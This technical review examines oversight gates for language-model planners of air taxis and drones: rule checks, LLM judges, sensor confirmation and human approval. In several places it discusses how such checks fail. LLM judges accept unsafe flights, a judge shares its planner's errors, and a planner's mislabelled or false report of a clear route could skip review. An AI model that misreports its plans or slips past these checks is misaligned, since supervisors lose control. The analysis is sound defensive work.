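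The guarantee covers the formula and the modelled route, but the formula may not match the rule, and the flight may not match the route. Ping and colleagues evaluate their formulas at separate time steps. With one step every 10 seconds, an aircraft at 120 knots would travel about 620 metres between steps, so it could cross the corner of a zone without the check detecting it. Shorter steps, or a geometric test of each leg, would solve this problem.

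The idea of putting temporal logic between a language model and a machine predates these drone systems. In 2023, Yang, Raman and colleagues proposed a "safety chip" for robots, which translated constraints from English into logic and blocked actions that would violate them. Later work has mostly improved the translation and added repair.

### A language model that looks up the regulation

A third method leaves the regulation in plain language and asks a language model to apply it. Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, built such an assistant for European drone rules. It works in four steps:

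1. People divide the regulation into passages by hand, one for each article or piece of guidance, and record where each came from.
2. For each question, software searches the passages by meaning and by shared words, then merges and reorders the results.
3. A language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, receives up to ten passages with instructions to use nothing else.
4. The model answers with citations, or states what information is missing.

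The assistant answers questions and also classifies planned operations. The user chooses from fixed options for the drone's mass, its altitude, the ground below, the type of airspace and whether the pilot can see the drone. The model then returns the likely regulatory pathway (the kind of authorisation process the flight needs), the initial ground risk, the initial air risk and the depth of assessment to expect. To test this, Immordino and colleagues had the model classify five reference operations ten times each and compared the majority answer for each operation with human-prepared labels.

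| Judgement | Consistency across runs | Majority answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory pathway | 83.3% | 66.6% |
| Ground risk | 86.7% | 80.3% |
| Air risk | 96.7% | 80.3% |
| Depth of assessment | 100% | 100% |

Five operations with one majority answer each can only give multiples of 20%, so 66.6% and 80.3% must come from some other count that the paper does not explain. The ranking is therefore more useful than the exact figures.

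Immordino and colleagues say the result for the pathway was weak because the pathway is sensitive to borderline interpretations and to fine distinctions that the simplified inputs do not settle. Ground risk is a coarser judgement that probably depends mostly on the drone's weight and what it flies over. The pathway depends on whether an operation meets a set of conditions, and one borderline condition can change the answer.

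A majority vote across runs removes random variation but not a mistake the model makes every time. For air risk, the runs agreed almost completely, yet about a fifth of the majority answers were wrong. An operator who used agreement between runs as a measure of confidence would have trusted those wrong answers.

When a question used the regulation's own wording, the assistant's search ranked the correct passage first every time, but only half of the answers counted as fully supported by the retrieved text. When the question was substantially reworded, the search missed the passage a quarter of the time, and retrieving more results did not help. A planner that describes a manoeuvre in everyday words could therefore get an answer based on the wrong article. Immordino and colleagues designed the assistant to help human assessors prepare documents, and these results do not justify letting it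 approve flights.

In *How Can LLMs and Knowledge Graphs Contribute to Robot Safety?*, Althobaiti, Ayala and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to label drone code safe or unsafe. They wrote Australian drone rules as triples, such as "drone, must not fly higher than, 120 metres", and turned them into a prompt. Of 40 unsafe samples, the model caught 4 without the rules and 16 with them. With the rules, it caught every violation of the altitude limit and the minimum distance from objects, but missed all 24 samples that involved flying too close to people or over them. A version with extra training caught 28 of the 40 but also rejected 12 of 40 safe samples. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a few lines of ordinary code could test the rules it applied perfectly.

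The newer judge in *AeroEval* also made serious errors. It has no geometric tools, so it must decide whether the drone kept clear of obstacles from a list of the drone's positions and a description of the obstacles in words. Experts rejected 12 of 15 test flights, and the judge accepted 3 of those 12. With so few cases, the true rate of wrongly accepting a bad flight could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 53%. These errors also make the system's headline success rate of 88% on complex missions less reliable, because the system's own validators decided which runs counted as successful.

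A language-model judge therefore offers no guarantee, and someone has to measure its error rate. In the FRAMe test, DeepSeek-R1 on its own wrote 164 invalid plans per 1,000. A judge that missed a quarter of those would let 41 through, whereas the geometric test would catch them all. The judge is better suited to finding the relevant rule and explaining to a person why a plan was refused.

### Can training make a planner follow the rules?

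Some researchers try to build compliance into the planner. *Safe and Economical UAV Trajectory Planning in Low-Altitude Airspace* (Gong, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combines the language model DeepSeek-R1 with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. A drone collects data from ground equipment and returns to a landing area. The learned controller normally chooses the drone's velocity, but the language model chooses it when a building, a restricted zone or another drone is close.

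The test took place in a flat simulation 500 metres square. It had two rules: stay out of no-fly zones, and fly at no more than 5 metres per second over residential areas. The hybrid collected about 99.5% of the data, with almost no collisions or speeding, and always landed.

Among the comparison methods, a simple program with handwritten rules never broke the speed limit, and DeepSeek-R1 alone broke it in 0.34% of tasks. They collected about 77% and 75% of the data, respectively. The hybrid's advantage was therefore that it got more work done while obeying rules that simple code could already obey. Its training also weighs the penalty for a violation against other goals, so violations remain possible. Gong and colleagues leave the question of how to handle changes in regulations to future work.

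*Integrating Neurosymbolic AI in Advanced Air Mobility* (Acharya, Sharifi and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter approach in which logical rules, often taken from FAA regulations, filter out a neural network's unsafe actions during training. It lists scaling and certification among the unsolved problems. A planner trained either way should have fewer plans rejected but still needs the gate.

### How a rule check goes wrong

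A checker can correctly apply a rule that does not cover the aircraft. The FAA generally classes eVTOLs as powered-lift, a category separate from airplanes and helicopters. Under the eCFR's *Requirements for Persons Operating Powered-Lift*, any provision in Parts 91 and 135 that names specific aircraft categories does not apply to powered-lift unless a special table refers to it. A search for "fuel reserve" could therefore return a regulation that does not apply to eVTOLs. The limits may also differ between companies. The FAA's notice *N 8900.750* (2025) lists new operator authorisations for powered-lift, one for minimum altitudes under visual flight rules and another for performance-based energy requirements. A checker built only from the public regulations would not contain these company-specific limits.

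Suppose the air taxi has 28 minutes of cruise in its battery and its operator keeps 20 in reserve, leaving the 8 usable minutes. A checker that applied the airplane's 30-minute reserve would reject both vertiports A and B, although the aircraft could easily reach either. It would also misapply section 91.151, which sets a condition for beginning a flight. A reserve is meant to be used when the original plan fails. Each coded rule therefore needs a record of the aircraft, operator and phase of flight it applies to.

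Translating a rule into logic can introduce errors that are hard to see. If "stay out of *C* until cleared" is written with the standard "until" operator, the formula also requires the clearance to arrive within the time window. An aircraft that never enters *C*, never receives a clearance and lands safely at A would violate the formula, so the gate would reject the safest plan available. The earlier version, "whenever it is inside *C*, it has a clearance", avoids this.

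Training greatly reduces such errors. Ping and colleagues trained a small model to translate instructions, and it produced exactly the right formula 98.0% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the same model with prompting alone. That still leaves about 80 wrong formulas in 4,000 test sentences, and the sentences were not aviation regulations. Experts can translate the regulations once, in advance, and test each formula on routes they know to be legal or illegal. Then only the passenger's request needs translating during operation, and a mistake there cannot remove a no-fly zone.

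A correct formula can still give the wrong answer if its data is out of date. The FAA reissues its main aeronautical data every 28 days, and temporary restrictions can appear at any time in between. If the zone on the way to B took effect after the air taxi last updated its map, the geometric test would pass the direct route without warning. Both the main plan and the fallback plan need current data, so a checker can record the time of each update and return no result when the data is older than a set limit.

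The regulations also change. The eCFR recorded amendments to Title 14, which covers all of aviation and space, on 27 May and 31 July 2026. A language model that relies on its training data will miss any amendment made after its training ended. Retrieval solves this only if someone keeps the stored passages current.

A judge can also make the same mistake as the planner. *AeroEval* by default uses the same model, o3-mini, to write programs and to judge them, and Astu and colleagues warn that the errors may be correlated. Using a different model as the judge does not fully solve this problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict as o3-mini on 13 of the 15 test flights. Since o3-mini wrongly accepted three flights and the two models disagreed on only two, Gemini must also have accepted at least one of the three. A geometric test will not repeat a model's misreading if it takes its coordinates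 from the official source rather than the planner's summary.

### Legal on paper, unsafe in the air

The revised route to B clears the zone by 120 metres more than the required margin and stays 100 feet under the ceiling. The checker tests these separately, and the route passes both tests. A crosswind, a position error and an altimeter error on the same flight could still use up both margins, and the checker has no rule limiting how many narrow margins a plan may combine. Engineers could add such a rule, but they would have to choose the limit themselves.

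Programmers can also create danger by leaving out parts of a regulation. Besides its 1,000-foot rule, section 91.119 requires aircraft everywhere to fly high enough that, if a power unit fails, they can make an emergency landing without "undue hazard" to people or property below. A flight 1,500 feet above a packed open-air concert might meet the first requirement but not the second. Programmers can easily encode the 1,000-foot minimum, but a check for undue hazard would need the crowd's location, the aircraft's glide range and a limit on acceptable risk. If the program checks only the 1,000-foot minimum but reports that the plan complies with section 91.119, the supervisor will reasonably assume that someone has considered the crowd.

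The gate should therefore have a third verdict, "not tested", and show it to the person who approves the plan. Section 91.13, the FAA's general ban on careless flying, would always get this verdict. AOPA explains that the ban exists because the FAA's specific rules could not cover every circumstance, and a program that encodes only those rules has the same gap.

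## Can sensors confirm that a plan is safe to fly?

The corrected route to vertiport B satisfies every coded rule, but the rule check has no data on whether a helicopter is crossing the route or another air taxi is standing on B's pad. Feasibility confirmation, the second gate, uses live sensor data to find out. It has to answer four questions:

- Is the path clear of other aircraft and obstacles?
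- Is the landing place free?
- Can the aircraft fly the plan with its present energy, wind and faults?
- Are the sensors giving true readings?

### Is the path clear?

Detect and avoid means sensors and software that find other aircraft or obstacles and steer clear of them. It works in four steps:

1. Detection: cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) pick up nearby objects. A radio receiver picks up ADS-B, the position reports that many aircraft broadcast.
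2. Tracking: software links successive detections of the same object and estimates its position and velocity.
3. Prediction: the software projects both paths forward to find how close the aircraft will come, and when.
4. Manoeuvre: if that distance is too small, the software chooses a turn, a climb, a descent or a change of speed, then repeats the calculation.

The prediction is simple if both aircraft hold a constant velocity. Let **r** be the other aircraft's position minus the air taxi's, and **v** its velocity minus the air taxi's. The time and distance of closest approach are

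*t*\* = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**) and *d* = |**r** + **v***t*\*|,

where the dot means multiplying the matching components and adding the results. A negative *t*\* means that the aircraft are already moving apart.

Suppose the air taxi is at (0, 0), flying east towards B at 120 knots, or 2 nautical miles a minute. A helicopter at the same height is at (4, −2.5), flying north at 90 knots, or 1.5 nautical miles a minute. Then **r** = (4, −2.5) and **v** = (−2, 1.5), so *t*\* = 11.75 / 6.25 = 1.88 minutes. At that moment the helicopter is (0.24, 0.32) from the air taxi, a distance of 0.4 nautical miles. If the operator requires a separation of 0.5 nautical miles, the plan fails. If the air taxi slows to 90 knots until the helicopter has passed, the minimum distance rises to 1.06 nautical miles and the flight takes about half a minute longer.

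The answer is sensitive to tracking errors. If the helicopter is actually flying at 80 knots, the original paths bring the two aircraft within 0.14 nautical miles of each other, about a third of the predicted distance. The software therefore has to allow for errors in its estimates and keep updating them.

Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, also define safety by the smallest distance between two aircraft along their paths. They then ask how large the aircraft could make that distance with the best possible manoeuvres. If it would still be too small, the conflict is already unavoidable, like the crash of the car 50 metres from the wall.

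A third aircraft complicates this, because an aircraft may be able to avoid each of the other two separately but have no manoeuvre that avoids both. Choi and colleagues point out that today's collision-avoidance systems assume at most two aircraft in a conflict and rely on earlier scheduling to prevent larger conflicts, which may not work in dense air taxi traffic. Their method trains aircraft to avoid crowding and then deals with the most urgent pair first. It reduced conflicts in simulated air taxi traffic and in tests with very small drones.

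A fixed obstacle can create the same problem. In February 2025, Amazon tested how its MK30 delivery drone handled an emergency landing. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone over the hovering MK30. According to the US accident investigator's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (NTSB, 2025), the MK30 detected the drone above, descended to avoid it and hit the cart.

### Which collision-avoidance system suits an air taxi?

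Airliners carry TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA is replacing it with a family of systems called ACAS X. According to GlobalSpec's summary of the standard for one variant, the variants share a design, but their surveillance and threat logic differ by type of aircraft. ACAS Xa and Xo are for aircraft that now use TCAS.

Xu is for larger drones. sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021) predicted that it would apply to drones over 55 pounds that fly above 400 feet. ASTM International and the standards body RTCA worked together on sXu, which is for small drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Air taxis need Xr, which is tuned for helicopters and eVTOLs and can serve an onboard crew or a remote operator (Rorie and Schmitz, 2023).

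Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* reports that in NASA's helicopter simulations, every pilot followed ACAS Xr's instructions in time and no near mid-air collision occurred. Each pilot flew only one aircraft, so the result doesn't show that a remote supervisor with three aircraft would react as quickly. This uncertainty supports Boeing's choice to have the aircraft carry out the avoidance manoeuvre itself.

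ADS-B reports are unencrypted, and some aircraft don't send them. Sagetech's *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report*, written for the FAA, describes how an aircraft can send its own radio query to another aircraft's transponder to verify an ADS-B report or detect an aircraft that sends none. The directional antennas that airliners use for these queries are often too big and heavy for drones and eVTOLs.

An aircraft cannot detect a crane or cable by radio query. In October 2025 two MK30s hit the same crane in Arizona, the second while the crane's operator was still investigating the first impact. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* gives the planned altitude as about 200 feet, while the crane's boom can reach about 300. In November 2025 another MK30 clipped an internet cable as it left a customer's garden in Texas. On 20 November 2026 one struck a fibre-optic cable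 near Detroit while climbing away from a delivery, lost a propeller and came down on a roof, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. Federal investigators have not yet established the cause. All these flights were real deliveries by small drones, but an air taxi could meet similar obstacles near a vertiport.

### Is the landing place free?

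At a vertiport, the gate can check the pad reservation against data from a camera or ground sensor at the pad. An emergency landing elsewhere takes more judgement, because a flat surface may be a busy car park or a school playground.

Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site*, published in February, gave this judgement to models that read both images and text. Their system narrows the choice in three stages:

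1. A fast image-recognition network labels the land in an aerial or satellite picture and discards unsuitable areas. A map check catches some of its mistakes, such as labelling forest as bare soil.
2. A multimodal model inspects a close-up of each remaining site and accepts or rejects it.
3. The model then ranks the accepted sites using nearby places such as schools and petrol stations, the time, the weather, local events and safety guidelines.

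To test the ranking, Hua and colleagues wrote 200 questions, half about Potsdam in Germany and half about Nanjing in China. Each question offered four sites, and people had marked the best and the worst. The model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro called the best site suitable and the worst unsuitable in 68% of the Potsdam questions and 67% of the Nanjing ones. It made a serious error, calling the best site unsuitable or the worst suitable, in 11% and 8% of the questions, respectively. Without the information on nearby places, serious errors rose to 28% and 27%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

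The paper also reports that the rate of serious errors falls to 5% when 80 difficult questions are excluded, but those questions make up two-fifths of the test. By these figures, about 6 of the 19 serious errors came from the 120 easier questions and 13 from the difficult ones, which gives the difficult questions an error rate of about 16%. They depended on details such as a square being empty at 5 a.m., and handling such details is the main reason to use a language model for this job.

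All these results come from stored pictures. A satellite image can show that a field is usually open but not whether people are standing in it now. Newer models may judge the pictures better, but they will still lack current information about the field.

Hua and colleagues recognise that the model may take too long to judge sites in an emergency, though they report no measured delay. Their first stage saves time by sending fewer sites to the model. They also suggest sending several questions in one request and preparing a regional map of landing risks in advance, so that the map would give an answer almost at once. An air taxi operator could have the model assess sites along the route before take-off, then use live sensors to check the chosen site for people.

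### Can a small model on board do better?

In *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (October 2026), Cai, Wu and colleagues measured the delay. Sending one small image over their field radio would take about 8 seconds, and hosted models took another 1.6 to 2.8 seconds on average to answer. An air taxi would cover about 620 metres in that time. It might have a faster radio link, but the model's delay would remain.

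The system runs entirely on a small computer that a drone can carry. Cameras and recognition software locate people and vehicles ten times a second. A very small language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, decides only whether a type of object moves and how much clearance it needs. The model answers once for each new type of object, in about 0.8 seconds, and the system stores the answer. A conventional planner computes the path.

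To make the answers reliable, the full system retrieves relevant safety information for the model and forces its output into a fixed format. Cai and colleagues ran 50 simulated landing trials per setting. A landing succeeded if the drone touched down within half a metre of the target without coming within a metre of a person.

| Landing success | Open field with moving people | Town | Forest edge |
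|---|---|---|---|
| Plain planner, no language model | 34% | 28% | 32% |
| With the unaided small model | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| With retrieval and fixed output format | 96% | 74% | 80% |

The unaided model made landings worse because its invented or malformed answers destabilised the planner. Cai and colleagues added retrieval and the fixed format together, so their experiment doesn't show how much each one helped. They leave to future work a comparison with a handwritten table of clearances, which could, for example, set a wide margin for people and a narrower one for parked cars. Even the full system failed 13 of its 50 landings in the town.

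They also flew a simulated drone along a street, 20 times with the full system and 20 with the plain planner. Collisions fell from 1.35 per flight with the plain planner to 0.45 with the full system. The system had already stored an answer for every type of object in these flights, so it did not use the language model. The full system also lengthened the path from 54.5 to 68.7 metres and made the sharpest manoeuvres 2.6 times as abrupt. A drone can usually tolerate a path 26% longer, but the same increase would extend the air taxi's 4-minute diversion to about 5 minutes.

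### Can the aircraft still fly the plan?

A path may be clear and still be too long for the battery. With airspeed *u* and headwind *w*, an aircraft takes a time of *D* / (*u* − *w*) to cover a distance *D*. The 10 nautical miles to vertiport A take 5 minutes in still air but 6.7 minutes against a 30-knot headwind, which cuts the spare battery time from 3 minutes to 1.3.

Faults also affect whether a plan is safe to fly. A weak battery may supply enough power for cruise but too little for the hover before landing, and a failed motor may rule out a vertical landing. The gate should therefore use the aircraft's measured performance instead of the figures in its manual. It should also require a new confirmation after any impact. In the February 2025 test, the MK30 came to rest beside the cart, then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

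### Can the gate trust its sensors?

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones shut off their motors in mid-air, four minutes apart, at the company's test range in Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account of the NTSB documents, reports that they were at 217 and 183 feet. Faulty lidar readings indicated that the drones had landed, so their software cut the power. For one of the crashes, RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's probable cause, "An improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power.

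Besides the lidar, the previous model, the MK27, had two squat switches, metal prongs that are pushed in when the drone touches the ground. Its software registered a landing only if two of the three sensors detected one, so a single false lidar reading would not have been enough. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. People familiar with the drone told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called it irresponsible to assume so, and the NTSB cited only the software update as the cause.

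The trigger is also in dispute. Bloomberg, citing the NTSB, reports that the update made the lidar more easily confused by rain, but FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Amazon has since added what it calls multiple sensor inputs, so that one bad lidar reading can no longer cause a crash, but it declined to explain how they work. The FAA approved the updates, including changes to altitude sensing, on 12 March 2025.

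No language model was involved, but a feasibility gate that relied on the same lidar would have received the same false height. A false height could also cause errors in the rule check. A useful cross-check measures the same thing by a different physical method, because two identical lidars running the same faulty update could give the same wrong reading.

A second instrument helps only if a person or software compares its readings with the first's. The Army helicopter in the fatal collision over Washington in January 2025 had a barometric altimeter, which infers height from air pressure, and a radio altimeter, which times a signal reflected from the surface. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the radio altimeter correctly read 278 feet. Yet the crew was flying above the route's maximum altitude, and the NTSB's probable causes included the Army's failure to make pilots aware of the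 barometric altimeters' error tolerances. Software can compare two such instruments continuously if it accounts for the height of the ground.

### Why a confirmation expires

An air taxi's sensors can check only the first part of a plan that takes minutes to fly. Suppose the air taxi flies at 120 knots and can detect other aircraft up to 2 nautical miles away. If a helicopter approaches head-on at 90 knots, the gap closes at 210 knots, leaving 34 seconds from detection to collision. The route to B is 8 nautical miles long, so when the diversion begins, the sensors cannot confirm that the last 6 are clear. Traffic reports from the ground can show aircraft beyond sensor range, but not whether another pilot will later turn.

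Even an object that was in view a moment ago may have moved. When a person disappears behind a parked vehicle, Cai and colleagues keep the person's last position on the drone's map for 3 seconds. A pedestrian walks about 4 metres in that time, and a wide safety margin can cover that distance. A helicopter at 90 knots travels about 140 metres, so for aircraft the software has to predict the new position.

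This affects the order of the gates. If the plan passes feasibility confirmation and the remote supervisor then takes a minute to approve it, the 34-second view of the traffic is out of date before the aircraft turns. The system should repeat the feasibility check after the approval arrives, and keep checking during the flight:

| Confirmed earlier | What may have changed | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
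| No conflicting traffic | An aircraft has turned or come into range | Continuously |
| No obstacles | A crane has gone up, or a cable has come into view | Continuously, including the climb after a landing |
| Pad free | Another aircraft has taken it | After approval, before the descent and during it |
| Enough energy | The wind has risen, or a detour has used the reserve | Every few seconds, for the plan and the fallback |
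| Sensors agree | Rain, dust or a fault has affected one of them | With every reading |

Because the fallback has to stay available, the gate should run the same checks on vertiport A until the landing at B is certain.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

A gate can accept a dangerous plan or reject a safe one, and making it stricter usually trades the first error for the second. Hua and colleagues measured both errors in their second stage, where five models accepted or rejected sites that people had also judged. The published rates correspond to these counts per 100 sites in each city:

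| Model | Potsdam: unsuitable sites accepted (of 43) | Potsdam: suitable sites rejected (of 57) | Nanjing: unsuitable sites accepted (of 37) | Nanjing: suitable sites rejected (of 63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 9 | 13 | 7 | 19 |
| Grok 4.20 | 13 | 17 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 24 | 4 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 20 | 5 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 28 | 8 | 23 |

Claude accepted only one unsuitable site in Potsdam but eight in Nanjing, so an operator cannot assume that an error rate measured in one city will hold in another. Hua and colleagues chose Doubao because it had the best average F1 score, which combines how often a model's acceptances are correct with the share of suitable sites it finds. The score does not reflect how much worse it is to land among people than to fly on to another site.

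Strictness is the obvious choice on the ground, because a missed hazard can kill people and a false alarm only delays the flight. A car can also pull over after a false alarm, but an air taxi has to keep flying. If each false traffic warning delayed the air taxi by half a minute, as slowing for the helicopter did, three of them would use up the 1.3 minutes left for reaching A against the wind. An unnecessary manoeuvre can also take the aircraft towards something else, as the MK30's descent did.

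Rejecting a suitable site matters less when many others are within reach. At Claude's Potsdam rate, the chance of rejecting every suitable site is 49% if there is one, 12% if there are three and 3% if there are five, assuming that the errors are independent. Similar-looking sites would probably share errors, which would make the last two figures too low. Before take-off, an operator can discard half the suitable sites along a route if plenty remain. An aircraft that must land within minutes needs a ranking of sites instead, so that it can still choose the least dangerous one when none passes the strict test.

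## Which actions need a person's approval, and can people judge them well and in time?

The diversion to vertiport B can pass the rule check and feasibility confirmation without being tested against some provisions, such as the ban on careless flying. Sadik and colleagues would send such a plan to a person if it is high-risk, but they don't define that term. The operator's definition determines how many requests each reviewer receives, and therefore how quickly and carefully they can answer.

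### What counts as high-risk?

An operator can use any of these criteria, or combine them:

- **Severity and likelihood:** the operator rates how bad the outcome could be and how probable it is, and requires approval above a chosen combination. No language-model planner has a flight record in air taxis, so the likelihood would be largely a guess.
- **Reversibility:** a supervisor can easily undo a change of speed, but can undo the turn towards B only while the aircraft can still reach A. The same diversion therefore becomes riskier by the minute.
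- **Novelty:** software compares the plan with earlier flights and sends unfamiliar ones to a person. This would flag a first landing at B, but not a familiar route where a crane went up overnight.
- **Uncertainty:** old data, disagreeing sensors or a "not tested" verdict triggers a review. Software should measure these directly, because a language model can be consistent and wrong, as Immordino and colleagues' assistant was about air risk.
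- **A fixed list:** named actions always need approval, such as a change of landing site or entry into controlled airspace. Engineers can test a list easily, but it covers only what its authors thought of.

A fixed list of actions that need approval, plus a few uncertainty triggers, is probably most practical because software can apply both without estimating the probability of an accident.

The choice of which actions need approval greatly affects the reviewer's workload. Suppose one reviewer handles twelve air taxis, and the planner proposes nine changes an hour for each. Three adjust only the speed, four alter the route or altitude, and two change the landing site or enter controlled airspace. The reviewer would have 108 decisions an hour if every change needed approval, but 24 if only changes to the landing site or entries into controlled airspace did.

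| Changes that need approval | Requests an hour | Requests a minute |
|---|---|---|
| All | 108 | 1.8 |
| All except speed changes | 72 | 1.2 |
| Landing site and controlled airspace only | 24 | 0.4 |

Boeing's rule is close to the first row, because its supervisor approves almost every change. But that supervisor oversees at most three aircraft, which would produce 27 requests an hour at the same rate. An operator can therefore use a broad definition of high risk if each reviewer oversees few aircraft.

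Software should work out the class from the plan's coordinates, official airspace data and the aircraft's energy, not from the planner's own description. If the gate relied on that description, a diversion labelled "minor route update" would skip the review. The label could be a simple error, like o4-mini's false report of a clear route.

It should also compare each new plan with the last one that a person approved. Otherwise, if only shifts of more than 1 nautical mile need approval, six shifts of half a nautical mile could move the route 3 nautical miles without a review.

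### What does silence mean?

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, describe ten levels of automation for decisions. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides and acts without consulting anyone. The levels around the middle correspond to three ways of involving a supervisor:

| Form | Level | What the system does | If the supervisor does not respond |
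|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | 5 | Carries out the plan only if the supervisor agrees | The aircraft does not divert to B |
| Veto within a time window | 6 | Announces the plan, waits for a set time, then carries it out | The aircraft diverts to B when the time is up |
| Monitoring with override | About 7 | Carries out the plan and informs the supervisor | The aircraft is already on its way to B |

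A veto system treats a supervisor's silence as consent, but the supervisor may be busy with another aircraft, have missed the message or have lost the radio link. Silence is a reasonable basis for slowing down to let a helicopter pass, which the supervisor can reverse a few seconds later, but a poor one for crossing controlled airspace to a new landing site.

Sadik and colleagues' design combines two of these forms. Silence stops the diversion to B but starts the fallback to A.

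A supervisor with a veto or an override answers fewer requests but has more to monitor. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues explain in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper on eVTOL aircraft, that when a machine has the authority to act but a person is responsible for the outcome, the person has to monitor the machine.

### What does the reviewer need to see?

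The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of its 2003 human factors design standard, recommends that users be able to visualise the consequences of a decision. It also recommends showing changing information in real time and, when workload is high, using spatial displays instead of text. For the diversion, a map could show both routes, the no-fly zone and nearby traffic, with these details beside it:

| Item | What the screen might show |
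|---|---|
| Rule verdict | Zone: pass, about 120 metres beyond the required margin. Ceiling: pass, by 100 feet. Clearance: received. Careless operation: not tested |
| Age of the sensor data | Traffic: 2 seconds. Pad at B: 15 seconds |
| Alternatives | B: 4.1 minutes. A: 5 minutes |
| Time left to answer | Less than 3 minutes, counting down |
| Fallback | A: pad free, checked 10 seconds ago. Starts automatically if no answer arrives |

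The screen shows the margins as well as the passes so that the reviewer can weigh narrow ones together.

The reviewer also needs to know what would happen after a refusal. Refusing B is easy if A is free and close, but if A's pad has just filled up, the reviewer may have to accept B's narrow margins or look for a third site.

The FAA chapter also advises against interrupting people at critical moments or when they are already busy. Software can delay a request for a small speed change while the supervisor deals with another aircraft's landing, but it can delay the diversion request only briefly.

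### How many aircraft can one person supervise?

In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues report a NASA simulation with 15 active-duty drone pilots. Each pilot flew three 40-minute sessions, controlling one, three or five large drones. They had to avoid other traffic while sending the drones to circle over assigned areas for a set time.

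| Result | 1 drone | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from traffic alert to avoidance command | 12.1 seconds | 15.0 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| Conflicts in which the aircraft came too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Average time spent circling beyond the assigned period | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 214 seconds |

Aircraft came too close to each other in only three cases, too few to show a trend, and only one of these resulted from a slow response. The large difference was in the circling task, which had a stopwatch but no alarm. The pilots responded to alarms and neglected tasks that had none. An approval request therefore needs an alarm, and so does any change that makes the fallback unavailable.

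The pilots were much slower when two of their drones had conflicts at once. They usually dealt first with the drone already on their main display, and took about 30 seconds to send a command to the other. Most said three drones were about as many as they could comfortably manage. Choosing an avoidance manoeuvre with the software's guidance, as they did, is also a narrower task than judging a whole diversion.

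*A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) estimates how much time radio calls alone would take. It uses recordings from a NASA simulation in which 12 licensed pilots supervised 4 or 12 air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. An average call took about 14 seconds. In the model, calls kept the pilot busy 28% of the time with 4 aircraft and 80% with 12. The average time to complete a call, including the wait before it, rose from 20 to 70 seconds.

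Studies cited by Saephan and Sadler found that performance drops when people are busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. By that standard, six to ten aircraft would be a suitable number for one pilot to supervise. However, the model leaves out all other work and assumes that the pilot switches between aircraft instantly. Saephan and Sadler also question whether the 40–70% range applies to this kind of supervision. In the original simulation, pilots often made mistakes such as using the wrong callsign, even with four aircraft.

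More recent NASA work suggests a limit of about four aircraft. Aerospace America reports that researchers at NASA's Langley centre showed operators static mock-ups of a screen with ten aircraft and concluded that going from four to ten would fundamentally change the task. A consultant who attended their January 2026 presentation understood them to say that more than four would be problematic.

*Wisk and NASA test one supervisor for three autonomous aircraft* (Aerospace Testing International, July 2026) reported a simulation of Boeing's proposed ratio in controlled airspace. Brinkmann reported in Aerospace America that the simulation lasted four days and included missed approaches and simultaneous emergencies. Wisk concluded that one supervisor can safely manage three aircraft, but its announcement gave no response times or error rates.

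The evidence on delivery drones is more favourable. The m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025) describes a study by Oregon State University and the delivery company Wing, in which pilots supervised drones from 10 to 24 launch sites. The number of sites did not greatly affect workload or awareness, although awareness fell when two traffic conflicts happened at once. Julie Adams, who presented the study, said that communication demands affected workload more than the number of aircraft did.

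*NASA Study* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024) reviews earlier work and lists limits per person ranging from 2 aircraft to 12 missiles, as well as one delivery service with 24 drones per person. These results are compatible because the supervisors had different jobs. A person can watch many drones that rarely need help, but far fewer air taxis that each need radio calls and approvals.

### Do people notice when the advice is wrong?

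Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two errors it causes, which are following incorrect advice and missing problems the system did not flag. A supervisor might approve a route through a closed zone because the planner described it as clear, or overlook a crowd because no check flagged one.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people rely on language models. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a model for up to five minutes each. The model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

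When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong model persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right model 67%. Without this feedback, participants could not tell from conversation alone which model was the better adviser, and the always-right model was no more persuasive (38%) than the always-wrong one (48%).

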